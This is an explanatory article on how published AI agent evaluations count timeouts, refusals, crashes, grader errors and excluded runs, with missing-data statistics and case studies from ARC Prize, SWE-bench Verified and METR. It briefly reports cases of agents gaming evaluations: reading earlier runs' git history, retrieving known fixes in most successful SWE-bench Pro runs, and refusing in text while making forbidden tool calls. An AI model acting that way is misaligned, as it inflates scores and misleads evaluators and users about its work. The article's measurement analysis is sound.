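# Timeouts, refusals, failed runs and after-the-fact changes in published agent evaluations

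## What an agent evaluation counts, and the ways a run can end

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps. In an agent evaluation, evaluators give an agent a set of tasks, check the result of each attempt and publish a score, usually the percentage of attempts that succeeded. Developers and their customers use these scores to compare systems. Some attempts end without a clear pass or fail because time runs out, the model declines the task, or the machine it works on crashes. Evaluators also discover faults in their own tests after seeing the results. The published score depends on how they handle the attempts affected by either problem.

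### One task from start to grade

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a typical coding task in which the agent must fix a login system that lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty. A task includes more than the written instruction. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists five parts for each task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work: the instruction, an environment (a container, which is a sealed-off computer system with the necessary files and programs), a known correct solution, the tests, and an allowance of processors, memory and time.

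A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, also called a trial, a sample, a rollout or an episode. The harness is the software that carries out the run. It opens a fresh container holding the faulty login code, then sends the model the instruction and a list of tools for reading files, editing files and running the tests. The model replies with a request, such as to read the file that checks passwords, and the harness carries it out and returns the output. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the run reaches a limit. The harness records every step. Anthropic distinguishes the agent harness, which gives a model its tools, from the evaluation harness, which starts the runs and collects the results. In ordinary use, "harness" covers both.

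The grader then checks the result. For the login task, it consists mainly of two tests, one that submits an empty password and one that submits no password value. The repaired system must reject both. The agent's closing message does not affect these tests, so an agent that wrongly reports fixing the login still fails. For work that tests cannot check, the grader may be a person or a second language model with a list of criteria.

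A score applies to a condition, which is one combination of model, harness and settings, and not to the model alone. For example, Buchanan and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4, run at Terminal-Bench's standard time limits, scored about 20 percentage points higher with OpenAI's Codex harness than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's baseline harness.

An agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, even under the same conditions, so evaluators usually run each task several times. Every run needs a clean start. In some of its internal evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the log of code changes) left by earlier runs.

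### How a run can end

Seven endings cover nearly everything that happens in practice.

| Ending | What happened | What the harness records |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The agent finished and its work is right | A normal stop, then a pass |
| Wrong result | The agent finished and its work is wrong | A normal stop, then a fail |
| Limit reached | The run used up its time, tokens, steps or money | A forced stop and the name of the limit |
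| Refusal | The model declined, or the provider's filter blocked the request | A normal stop with little work done, or an error or empty reply from the provider |
| Infrastructure error | Equipment or a service around the agent failed | A software error, a lost connection or a dead container |
| Grader error | The grader crashed or gave a wrong verdict | An error after the agent stopped, or nothing unusual |
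| Invalidated afterwards | A later review found that the result should not stand | An ordinary pass or fail |

The right-hand column is all the evidence available when a run stops, and it often fits more than one row.

Running out of memory is the standard example of an infrastructure error that the agent may have caused. The system kills a container if the programs inside it exceed its memory limit, and the harness logs an infrastructure error, just as it would after a hardware fault. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a Terminal-Bench task, bn-fit-modify, that asks for a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some AI models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, and under a tight limit the system kills the container during the installation, before they have written any of the solution. Other models use Python's standard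 library and stay well below the limit. Anthropic ran the whole benchmark under six resource settings with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of runs under strict limits to 0.5% with no cap. Many of the logged infrastructure errors therefore depended on how much memory the agent's approach needed and how much the evaluator allowed.

Some harnesses use a fixed rule to decide whether the agent or the environment is at fault for a failure. MASEval's *Exception Handling*, the documentation of an open-source evaluation library, suggests drawing the line at the point where a tool checks its input. The agent is at fault if it passes text where the tool expects a number, and the environment is at fault if the tool fails after receiving valid input. This rule is easy to apply and works well for a database that stops responding. It works badly for bn-fit-modify,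 where the installation command is valid but the agent's strategy is still part of the cause.

A timeout is ambiguous in a different way, because it shows why the run stopped but not whether the work was done. Terminal-Bench grades whatever the agent has left behind when time runs out, and 11.8% of the graded timeouts in the analysis by Buchanan and colleagues pass, so a run can be both a timeout and a success. Inspect, the evaluation framework of UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute), also treats reaching a limit as an early exit without an error and still scores the run, though it nearly always marks the run as incorrect. A timeout can also have a cause outside the agent. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because its API responds more slowly under heavy traffic, but has not measured the effect. Buchanan and colleagues count a timeout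 as an outcome of the agent only if it happens during the agent's work, not while the container is still being prepared.

Refusals are hard to recognise from the log. If the model declines in words, the harness records a normal stop, the tests fail because the login code is unchanged, and the run looks like a wrong result. If the provider's filter blocks the request, the run can look like an outage. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, found this in the code of lighteval, an evaluation library, which returns the same empty response when a content filter blocks a request and when repeated connection attempts fail, and scores both as zero. A written refusal can also be misleading. In the published records of GAP, a benchmark of safety in tool use, Masters and colleagues found 4,855 responses whose text was labelled "safe", of which 1,002 contained forbidden tool calls. In 997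 of those, the model visibly refused the request and made the forbidden call anyway.

A crash can look like a success when the correct behaviour is to do nothing. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, include 175 cases in which the agent should investigate and then leave everything as it is, for example by not issuing a refund. A run that crashes early also issues no refund, so they require proof that the agent completed the investigation. They do not count an unscored run as a refusal or as successful restraint.

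When a grader crashes or returns something unusable, the harness can at least log the error, but projects differ in how they score it. If a judge model's reply cannot be parsed, the testing tool promptfoo records a fail with a score of zero, while the code of FastChat, which produces the MT-Bench scores for chat models, marks the item with −1 and removes it before taking the average. Errors are harder to notice when the grader runs normally but gives the wrong result. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after a researcher fixed the bugs and switched to a less restrictive harness, so the grader accounts for only some of the gain. Errors in the agent's favour attract fewer complaints. In the Terminal-Bench task overfull-hbox, a broken build left the grader with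 nothing to compare against, and it passed wrong outputs. The task's pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair.

A run can be counted as a success even when the agent looked up the answer. Cursor, which sells a coding agent and has its own model, used an agent to review runs on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs. Cursor found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the existing fix instead of deriving it in 63% of its successful runs. How much of the score this invalidates is debatable. Excluding those runs from the successes would cut the score from 87.1% to about 32%. But when Cursor sealed the git history, restricted internet access and ran the evaluation again, the model scored 73.0%, so it could presumably have solved many of the tasks without looking up the answer.

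Because the classes overlap, a log with a single status per run loses information. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes an option in Inspect to score a run that ended in an error on the state it had reached, and to store both the error and the score. An evaluator who keeps both can decide later how to count the run, and readers can check that decision.

### Planned runs, coverage and the reporting rule

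Evaluators count the same endings differently. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, counts refusals, malformed output and exhausted budgets as failures of the agent, but retries runs that end in a temporary fault of the provider, the container or the grader. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests everyday digital work, excludes any attempt interrupted by a timeout or an execution failure and repeats it until one run finishes cleanly. MASEval leaves timeouts out of the score by default. An agent that often runs out of time would fare worse under *MultiVerse*'s policy than under the other two.

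Masters and colleagues use the term "reporting rule" for the procedure that turns a set of runs into a published score. It includes the grader, the treatment of failed runs and the formula that combines the results. For a plain success rate, most of the disagreement is about the denominator. MASEval's documentation gives an example with 100 tasks, of which 92 enter the score and 60 succeed. The library divides 60 by 92 and reports 65.22%, while dividing by all 100 would give 60%.

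To see what a rule has left out, a reader needs the number of planned runs: all the runs that the evaluation set out to do, whatever became of them. It is the number of tasks multiplied by the runs per task and by the number of conditions. Lin and colleagues gave ten agents 656 cases three times each, which makes 19,680 planned runs. They define coverage as scored runs divided by planned runs. In the MASEval example coverage is 92%. (Buchanan and colleagues use "coverage" for something else, the chance that at least one of several runs succeeds.)

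Lin and colleagues had 100% coverage in their main evaluation, but their smaller follow-up shows why one overall figure is not enough. In the follow-up, they obtained scores for 1,786 of 1,980 planned runs, or 90%. Six of the ten agents had no gaps. The two agents built on the Qwen3.8 model had 184 of the 194 missing scores, and each had scores for little more than half of its planned runs. Lin and colleagues published the coverage of those two agents but withheld their accuracy. That seems right, because readers could have learned almost nothing about the Qwen results from the 90% average.

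Gaps of this size are not rare. When Buchanan and colleagues analyzed how agents fail on Terminal-Bench, they kept only passes, completed wrong answers and timeouts, which excluded roughly 27% of the runs as infrastructure errors. They report the figure, so readers can take it into account. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that evaluators should count errors such as a missing grader or a lost workspace without blaming the agent for them, because a set that repeatedly loses runs to failures no longer represents the intended sample.

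High coverage doesn't show how many times failed runs were repeated. EverydayBench ends with 1,771 graded runs, one for each planned run of 23 agents on 77 tasks, and that total would be the same however many retries the agents had needed. An evaluation that repeats failed runs should report the number of attempts alongside its coverage.

An invented evaluation illustrates the choices. It has 100 tasks, and each agent runs each one twice, for 200 planned runs per agent. Each run appears in one row. None of the timed-out runs left work that would pass the tests.

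| Ending | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 100 | 110 |
| Wrong result | 50 | 76 |
| Timeout | 30 | 8 |
| Refusal | 10 | 4 |
| Infrastructure error | 10 | 2 |
| Planned runs | 200 | 200 |

The score of each agent depends on which of these rows go into the denominator.

### What evaluation software shows by default

Readers can work out such alternatives only if somebody publishes the rows. In *Rollout Cards*, a May 2026 paper that proposes a format for publishing the records behind a score, Masters and colleagues examined whether widely used software publishes them. They chose 50 public code repositories, fixed a version of each in April 2026, and read the code to see what happens to a run when the model, the environment or the grader fails. A repository qualified if its developers had worked on it within the past year, it produced a number that a paper might cite, and it calculated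 that number itself. The repositories had from about 150 to about 40,000 stars on GitHub.

None of the 50 showed the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score. Masters and colleagues graded how badly each repository hid its failures and sorted the entries into three groups:

- 31 entries dropped failures with no visible counter. AgentBench, for instance, divides by the runs that ended without an error, and AgentBoard writes timeouts to a separate error file and never adds them to the list of scores.
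- 11 absorbed failures into the score. In OpenAI's evals library, one benchmark treats an error as a wrong answer.
- 9 logged failures somewhere, but away from the score. HELM, a broad test suite for language models, keeps enough in its full output files for a reader to reconstruct the losses.

These add up to 51 because one repository, OpenAI's simple-evals, is counted twice. It is among the 11 because its code for the SimpleQA benchmark labels an answer "not attempted" when it cannot parse the judge's verdict, and then leaves such answers out of the reported accuracy. It is also among the 9 because the rest of the repository handles failures more openly.

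The finding that no repository showed the counts is more reliable than the split. The sample was deliberately selected across categories, so 31 out of 51 does not estimate how common the practice is in general. Fifteen of the 50 repositories are frameworks for training models, where a lost run distorts the training signal and may never affect a benchmark score. The group labels are also rough. The 31 include aider, a coding assistant whose benchmark code keeps a crashed run in the denominator and gives it no credit. That absorbs the failure, whatever the label says, and some evaluators would defend it as the stricter way to count. Inspect is among the 9 even though, according to UK AISI's *Errors and Limits*, it warns the user on screen when some runs have failed and gone unscored. Only the person running the evaluation sees that warning, so readers of the published score learn of the failures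 only if that person reports the number, as Lin and colleagues did.

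## Why leaving out runs changes the score

In the invented evaluation above, agent A succeeds in 100 of its 200 planned runs and agent B in 110 of its 200, so A scores 50% and B 55%. If an evaluator leaves out timeouts, refusals and infrastructure errors, 150 of A's runs and 186 of B's remain. A then scores 66.7% and B 59.1%, which puts A ahead even though B succeeded in more runs.

| Runs left out of the denominator | Agent A | Agent B |
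|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Infrastructure errors | 52.6% | 55.6% |
| Timeouts | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| Timeouts, refusals and infrastructure errors | 66.7% | 59.1% |

Dropping only the timeouts puts A ahead of B, because A has 30 timeouts and B has 8. Dropping only the infrastructure errors raises A's score by 2.6 points, but B still scores higher.

### The size of the bias

For each planned run, Y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it does not, and R is 1 if the evaluator keeps the run and 0 if the evaluator drops it. The score with nothing left out is E[Y], the average of Y over all planned runs. The coverage is P(R = 1), the share of planned runs the evaluator keeps.

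The score over kept runs is E[YR] / P(R = 1), since the product YR equals 1 only for a success that the evaluator kept. The covariance of Y and R, which measures whether the two tend to be high together, is E[YR] − E[Y] × P(R = 1). Solving this for E[YR] and dividing by the coverage gives:

score over kept runs = E[Y] + Cov(Y, R) / P(R = 1)

The last term is the bias. Agent A has a coverage of 0.75, and all its successes are in the kept runs, so E[YR] and E[Y] are both 0.5. The covariance is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.125, and dividing by 0.75 gives a bias of 16.7 points. For agent B, the covariance is 0.55 − 0.55 × 0.93 = 0.0385, and dividing by 0.93 gives a bias of 4.1 points.

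Dropping runs is therefore harmless only if the covariance is zero, which means that the dropped runs would succeed exactly as often as the kept ones. The same bias can be written in a form that is easier to use on a published score:

bias = share of runs dropped × (success rate of kept runs − success rate of dropped runs)

Agent A loses 25% of its runs. Its success rate is 66.7% on the runs that were kept and zero on those left out, which again gives a bias of 16.7 points. Leaving out a small share of runs can change a score only slightly, whatever the reason for leaving them out. When two agents are compared, the error in the gap between them is the difference between their biases. Here that difference is 12.5 points, which turns A's 5-point deficit into a 7.5-point lead. If both agents had the same bias, the gap would stay the same.

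The covariance can also be negative. For example, a grader that crashes on unusual but correct solutions removes successful runs, so the score over the remaining runs is too low.

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derived this formula for surveys, where R marks the people who answer. It splits the bias into three factors: the correlation between R and Y, the quantity √((1 − f)/f), where f is the coverage, and the standard deviation of Y. For agent A these are 0.577, 0.577 and 0.5, and their product is again 0.167. The number of runs is not a factor, so a larger evaluation with the same coverage and correlation has the same bias.

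Meng's main example is a survey about the 2016 US presidential election. If about 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, had reported whether they would vote for Donald Trump, a correlation of about −0.005 between reporting and voting for Trump would have made the result no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. Meng writes, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Agent A's 66.7% has a standard error of about 3.8 points if its 150 kept runs are independent. Ten times as many runs would cut the standard error to 1.2 points but leave the 16.7-point bias unchanged.

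The formula covers only the effect of leaving out runs. It treats the recorded outcomes as correct, so it does not account for a grader that passes wrong answers.

### Why the run is missing

To use the formula, an evaluator needs a value of Y for the dropped runs. For agent A's timeouts, Y is zero because none of them left work that would pass the tests. But if a container fails two minutes into a run, nobody knows whether the agent would have solved the task. Y is then a hypothetical result, and the evaluator has to reason about why the run is missing. Statisticians sort these reasons into three classes, which go back to Donald Rubin's 1976 work on missing data.

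Runs are **missing completely at random** when their loss has nothing to do with the agent, the task or the outcome. A power cut that stops the 20 runs in progress comes close, but it is more likely to stop long runs than short ones. Dropping runs that are missing completely at random makes the score less precise but does not bias it.

Runs are **missing at random** when the chance of losing a run depends only on things the evaluator has recorded, so the loss can follow a pattern despite the name. Suppose an agent would succeed in 90% of 100 runs on small code repositories and 30% of 100 runs on large ones, for a true score of 60%. The disk fills up in half of the runs on large repositories, regardless of how well the agent is doing. The evaluator is left with 90 successes in 100 runs on small repositories and 15 in 50 on large ones, and the plain average is 70%. Averaging each group separately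 and weighting the two equally, as planned, brings back the 60%. The same correction works task by task, provided that every task keeps at least one run.

Runs are **missing not at random** when their loss depends on the outcome itself, even after the evaluator accounts for everything on record. Timeouts are the obvious example. On a single task, an agent finishes when it finds the fault quickly, but on a bad attempt it makes no progress until time runs out. Weighting by task cannot correct for this, because the lost runs differ from the kept runs on the same task.

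Lost runs are easily put in a class that understates their effect on the score. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates all three classes of missing data to test a statistical model of benchmark results, and it lists slow connections, rate limits and safety refusals as sources of data missing completely at random. Rate limits only roughly fit that class, since an agent that makes more calls runs into them more often. Refusals hardly fit it, because a model declines some tasks and accepts others. The same paper gives tasks that trigger safety mechanisms as an example of data missing not at random, which is the better class for refusals.

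The kept runs alone cannot show which class of missing data applies, but the pattern of losses can rule out the most convenient class, in which runs are lost purely at random. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) planned three outputs for each of 209 pairs of a model and a prompt, or 627 outputs, and ended with 557. Four pairs lost all three outputs, compared with about 0.3 expected if the same number of losses had fallen independently across the plan. The paper also concludes that a model that fails on a prompt is more likely to fail on it again, and it describes the remaining data as mildly biased toward models that complete their runs.

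Excluding damaged runs can also make a result look worse. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) tests whether models can rewrite their own harness to play better in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games. Provider failures and other interruptions affected some runs, which the researchers recovered or restarted. As a check, they excluded all seven sequences of harness versions in which an interruption had affected a run needed to measure the gain. All seven had improved, so excluding them reduced the gain on games held back for testing to 1.02. The researchers acknowledge that the excluded results are not missing at random.

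### Best and worst cases

An evaluator who cannot say why runs are missing can still work out how much they could matter. The lowest possible score counts every missing run as a failure, and the highest counts every one as a success:

lowest = successes / planned runs

highest = (successes + missing runs) / planned runs

The gap between the lowest and highest possible scores is the share of missing runs, or one minus the coverage. Missing runs can move a score by at most 2 percentage points at 98% coverage, but by up to 40 at 60% coverage.

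Timeouts and refusals are known failures, so only the infrastructure errors, 10 for agent A and 2 for agent B, have unknown outcomes. If the timeouts and refusals count as failures, A's score lies between 50% and 55% and B's between 55% and 56%. A can at best tie with B, and only if A would have solved all ten of its interrupted tasks and B neither of its two. If the evaluator knew nothing about the timeouts and refusals either, the ranges would be 50–75% for A and 55–62% for B, and because these overlap, the data would not settle which agent is better. Classifying how each run ended therefore helps this comparison far more than collecting more runs would.

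*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), a study of whether models that search the web show human-like biases, uses bounds that keep every observed outcome and let each missing one be zero or one. In its strictest set of runs, only Claude Fable 5 returned empty responses. They made up 2.2% of its responses in the sunk-cost test, 17.5% in the confirmation-bias test and 19.6% in the anchoring test. A success rate with 19.6% of its responses missing can lie anywhere in a range almost 20 points wide, so the missing responses could change the anchoring result far more than the sunk-cost one.

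Some designs drop runs in pairs. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) studies agents on long security tasks using pairs of runs that start from the same random seed, one with an intervention partway through and one with a placebo. In its study of Gemini 3.7, the main analysis includes a pair only if both runs reach the intervention point and neither has an infrastructure failure. Excluding one run therefore removes the other too, but the two groups stay matched. Where exclusions affect the pairs, the paper also reports the extreme bounds, separately from the main result.

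Bounds cover only the uncertainty from missing runs. An interval that also accounts for sampling error is somewhat wider.

### Counting everyone who started

Medical researchers have the same problem when patients drop out of a trial. Suppose half the patients receive a new drug, and some of them stop taking it because it makes them ill. A researcher who compares only the patients who finished treatment has removed the drug's worst cases from the drug group. Intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by keeping all patients in the group they were first assigned to, whether or not they followed the treatment.

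*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) applies the rule to AI tools instead of drugs and gives two reasons for it. The rule preserves the random assignment that made the groups comparable, and it reflects real conditions, in which some people who are offered a tool never adopt it. The measured effect is usually smaller because it includes people who did not use the tool.

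The intention-to-treat rule for the denominator carries over to agents. The evaluator fixes the list of runs in advance and counts every one under the condition it started in. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for comparing how efficiently models reason in different languages, explicitly adopts intention-to-treat. A model told to reason in one language may mix in another or write no reasoning at all, but its run still counts under the assigned language. The plan counts timeouts, cut-off answers and out-of-memory errors as failures, along with requests that the system rejects for their content before the model produces anything. If evidence is damaged, the plan puts the affected claims on hold rather than counting it against the model.

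*FIRE* (2026), which tests ways of making a coding agent more reliable on Terminal-Bench tasks, similarly counts timeouts and agent failures as failures and replaces an attempt only if it ended before the model had a fair chance at the task. The researchers set the replacement rule in advance.

Other parts of the medical idea apply less well to agent evaluations. Most evaluations give every agent every task, so there is no random assignment to protect. The comparison is fair because the agents are scored on the same tasks, which is no longer true when exclusions are uneven. An evaluator can also restart a run, which a doctor cannot do with a patient, although repeating runs until they finish cleanly introduces its own bias.

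The largest difference arises when an outcome is unknown. Intention-to-treat analysis determines which group a patient belongs to, but it doesn't supply a result for a patient who moved away and stopped responding. A timed-out run still has an outcome to record, like a patient who gave up the drug but came to the final examination. When a run's container dies, the outcome is unknown, as it is for the patient who moved away, and scoring the run as zero is a guess that assumes the worst possible result.

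Counting infrastructure errors as failures also mixes faults in the evaluator's equipment into the agent's score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, did this on purpose when it compared companies that serve the same open models. It scored API errors as failures after up to three retries, and companies that returned many rate-limit errors scored substantially lower. Because the models were the same, those lost points reflected the quality of the service. For a reader who wants to know how often an agent completes a task, counting timeouts and refusals as failures is a sound default, but for infrastructure errors it is more honest to report a range of possible scores than to count each error as a zero.

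### Thirty-seven answers out of a hundred

In April 2025, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs reasoning benchmarks, tested two new OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. The scores are now out of date, but few published evaluations show the effect of missing results so clearly. The main test was ARC-AGI-1, in which a model sees a few examples of how coloured grids change and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The models did not use tools as agents do, but missing results affect the score in the same way.

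ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports results for both models at low, medium and high reasoning, settings that control how long a model works on a problem before answering. At high reasoning, most requests failed or timed out, and o3 returned answers to 37 of the 100 tasks in the semi-private test set, getting 82% of those right. At medium reasoning, it returned answers to 93 tasks. ARC Prize scored the other seven as wrong and published a score of 53%.

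The number of correct answers at high reasoning was about 0.82 × 37, or 30. If the model would have failed all 63 missing tasks, its score was about 30%. If it would have solved all of them, the score was (30 + 63) / 100, or about 93%. The same calculation for the other conditions gives:

| Condition | Tasks returned | Accuracy on returned tasks | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
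| o3, medium reasoning | 93 | 57% | 53% | 60% |
| o3, high reasoning | 37 | 82% | 30% | 93% |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 29 | 89% | 26% | 97% |

For o3 at medium reasoning, the score ranges from 53% to 57% depending on the rule, and it could not have exceeded 60%. At high reasoning, the bounds are too wide to tell whether the extra reasoning helped. A reader who compared 82% at high reasoning with 53% at medium would have credited the extra reasoning with a 29-point gain.

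ARC Prize found good evidence that the missing tasks were harder. Answers that came back earlier were right more often, and wrong answers tended to use more tokens. Models with less computing power were also less likely to solve the tasks that never came back at high reasoning than the tasks that did. This last check is the most useful for other evaluators because it compares lost tasks with kept tasks using runs that finished. All of this evidence points to a positive covariance between finishing and succeeding.

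ARC Prize kept the high-reasoning results off its leaderboard and called them, at best, an upper bound. The strict upper bound is 93%, which counts every missing task as solved. The observed 82% is an upper bound only if the missing tasks are no easier than the ones that returned, which the evidence from order and difficulty supports.

A later ARC Prize article, *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, from around mid-2025, provides a check on the ceiling. It lists scores at high reasoning of 60.8% for o3 and 58.7% for o4-mini but does not state how many tasks returned. If o3's true score in the April runs was also close to 60.8%, the 82% was about 21 points too high, and o3 would have solved roughly 48% of the 63 missing tasks.

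The article also describes a likely cause of the timeouts, which is that ARC Prize's harness used only synchronous requests. These keep a connection open until the whole answer is ready, and they consistently timed out when models reasoned for longer, so the request method partly determined which answers were received. Some providers had begun to offer alternatives to handle such failures, such as OpenAI's background mode.

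Neither simple rule fits this case well. Dropping the missing tasks gives 82%, and scoring them as zero gives 30%, about half the later figure. Counting every planned run is a good rule when the agent is responsible for the missing results, but here the connection caused at least some of them. Leaving the result unranked was right, because only 37% of the tasks had results and the cause of the gaps was unclear.

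### Tasks that everybody leaves out, and tasks that only some do

ARC Prize lost results while the models were running, but evaluators also leave out whole tasks before any model attempts them, usually because the tasks do not work on their machines. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from public Python projects, has the best-documented examples.

When OpenAI tested GPT-4.1, it left out 23 of the 500 tasks because their known correct solutions could not run on its infrastructure. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* lists all 23 and reports that the model's score falls from 54.6% to 52.1% if they count as zero. The lower score is 54.6% × 477/500, or about 260 tasks solved out of 500. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) uses the same 477 tasks for GPT-5 and the older o3, so their scores can be adjusted the same way.

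| Model | Published score, 477 tasks | All 23 omitted tasks failed | All 23 omitted tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.6% | 52.1% | 56.7% |
| o3 | 69.1% | 65.9% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 71.5% | 76.1% |

The same 23 tasks are missing for all three models, so scoring them as zero multiplies every score by 477/500. This reduces GPT-5's lead over o3 only from 5.8 points to 5.5. Even if o3 would have solved all 23 tasks and GPT-5 none, GPT-5 would still lead by about one point. Leaving out the same tasks for every model can make all the scores a little too high or too low, but here it cannot change the order of these two models.

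Comparisons across different task sets are less safe. A rival model that scored 53% on all 500 tasks would trail GPT-4.1's published 54.6% but lead the recalculated 52.1%, and we would need the results for the 23 missing tasks to know which model is ahead. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) gave GPT-5.1 a score of 76.3% on all 500 tasks, which is 1.4 points above the 74.9% from GPT-5's launch. But the same announcement gives GPT-5 a score of 72.8% on all 500, which makes the improvement 3.5 points.

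The 72.8% is also a rough check on the bounds, since it falls within GPT-5's range of 71.5% to 76.1%. If GPT-5 had performed exactly as before on the other 477 tasks, it would have solved about 7 of the 23 omitted tasks, which would make them much harder than average, at least on OpenAI's machines. This inference is weak because the setup may have changed between August and November, and scores vary by several tasks from run to run.

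Other organisations left out other tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its systems. Some have tests that need network access, and others need versions of supporting software that conflict with the project. Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later releases. A table that collects scores from company announcements can therefore mix at least three versions of the benchmark under one name.

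Epoch AI left out 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. It calculates that this can change a score by at most 3.2 points and argues that the real effect is far smaller. On a public leaderboard run by the benchmark's developers, GPT-5 Mini scores 59.9% with all tasks and 59.8% without those 16. Models on that leaderboard had also solved 11 of the 16 at least once. This shows that most of the 16 are possible, but not that they are of average difficulty, because even a hard task may be solved once when many models try it. The GPT-5 Mini comparison is better evidence, but it covers only one model.

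Leaving out a task because its known solution fails is easier to defend than leaving out a run because the agent timed out, because the evaluator can decide before seeing how any agent performs and the decision applies equally to every agent. Publishing the list of omitted tasks, as OpenAI did, lets anyone with results for individual tasks recompute another agent's score on the same 477 tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, which is a more serious problem than a few missing tasks, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

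### Missing patches and missing people

When exclusions depend on what each agent did, two agents can lose very different numbers of runs on the same tasks. SWE-agent and Agentless, two harnesses for repairing software, both have public results on SWE-bench Verified with the same version of GPT-4o. SWE-agent submitted no patch (the file of proposed code changes) for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for 4. Masters and colleagues calculated that Agentless leads by 15.6 points when missing patches count as failures, and by 13.3 points when each agent is scored only on the patches it submitted.

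Counting missing patches as failures instead of dropping them accounts for 2.3 points of the gap between Agentless and SWE-agent, about a seventh. The gaps under the two rules imply scores of roughly 23% for SWE-agent and 39% for Agentless over all 500 tasks. Dropping the missing patches raises SWE-agent's score by between two and three points and Agentless's by about a third of a point, because SWE-agent has more of them. Agentless is clearly ahead either way, but the same difference in missing patches could have decided the order of two harnesses only two points apart.

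Here the stricter count seems right, because a user who asks for a repair and receives nothing has not been helped, and producing no patch is itself an outcome of the run. But the software's default may determine the count before anyone has considered the question. Masters and colleagues examined how the code of several projects handles a container that times out during testing. The official SWE-bench code counts the task as a failure and keeps it in the denominator. SWE-agent and its smaller relative mini-SWE-agent omit the task from the submission, which reduces the denominator by one.

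Human runs can be left out too. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, describes a model by its time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half of the time. Task length is the time skilled people need, so METR pays people to do the tasks and times them. In January 2026, one of the method's main authors explained that the estimates of task length exclude failed human attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

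Leaving out failed attempts shortens the estimated task times. Suppose that two people finish a task in two and three hours, and a third gives up after eight. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is about 2.4 hours here. The third person's attempt suggests that they would have needed more than eight hours. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, can use this partial observation. Even if the third person had been about to finish, including their eight hours would raise the mean to about 3.6. METR's author accepts that using failed attempts this way would lengthen the measured tasks.

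Leaving out the attempts people gave up on makes AI systems look less capable, because longer task lengths would give longer time horizons to the models that complete them. The size of the effect depends on why people gave up. If the cause was a broken computer or a lack of interest, even eight hours of work shows little about the task, and leaving the attempt out only makes the estimate less precise. If the task was too hard, the published lengths are too short, and the error is probably largest for the longest tasks, where people have the most time to fail.

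## Timeouts and other limits

When the harness stops an agent after 15 minutes, the run is a partial observation, like the person in the METR example who gives up after eight hours. How to interpret the run depends on what used up the time. The agent may have worked inefficiently, the provider may have responded slowly, or a program may have taken a long time to run.

### The limits that can stop a run

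Most harnesses combine several limits, and each is sensitive to something besides the agent.

| Limit | What happens at the limit | Other influences |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole run | The run ends | Provider's speed, queues, hardware |
| Working time | The run ends | Provider's speed on successful requests, hardware |
| Time per command | The command ends and the agent carries on | Hardware, network |
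| Time per model request | The harness repeats the request or gives up | Provider's speed |
| Tokens | The run ends | How the provider counts tokens |
| Steps | The run ends | How the harness defines a step |
| Cost | The run ends | Prices and discounts |

In *VEX-Bench* (2026), models timed out for different reasons under the same limit. The benchmark tests whether agents can tell if a known vulnerability in a software component affects a project that uses it. Each run had 10 minutes, and 98.2% of runs finished in time. Kimi K2.6 timed out in 3.1% of its runs, mainly because it analyzed large code repositories at length. MiniMax-M2.7 timed out in 12.0%, mainly because its API responded slowly. Its timeout rate alone would suggest that it was the slowest of the nine models, but its median run took only 91 seconds, the second-shortest.

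Working time, as measured in UK AISI's evaluation framework Inspect, is meant to exclude delays the agent didn't cause. It leaves out time spent waiting for a connection or retrying failed requests, for example because of a rate limit. Slow requests that succeed still count, so a working-time limit would not fully protect a model with a slow API. Inspect can also undercount working time, which lets a run last much longer than its working limit, so UK AISI advises limiting the run's total time as well.

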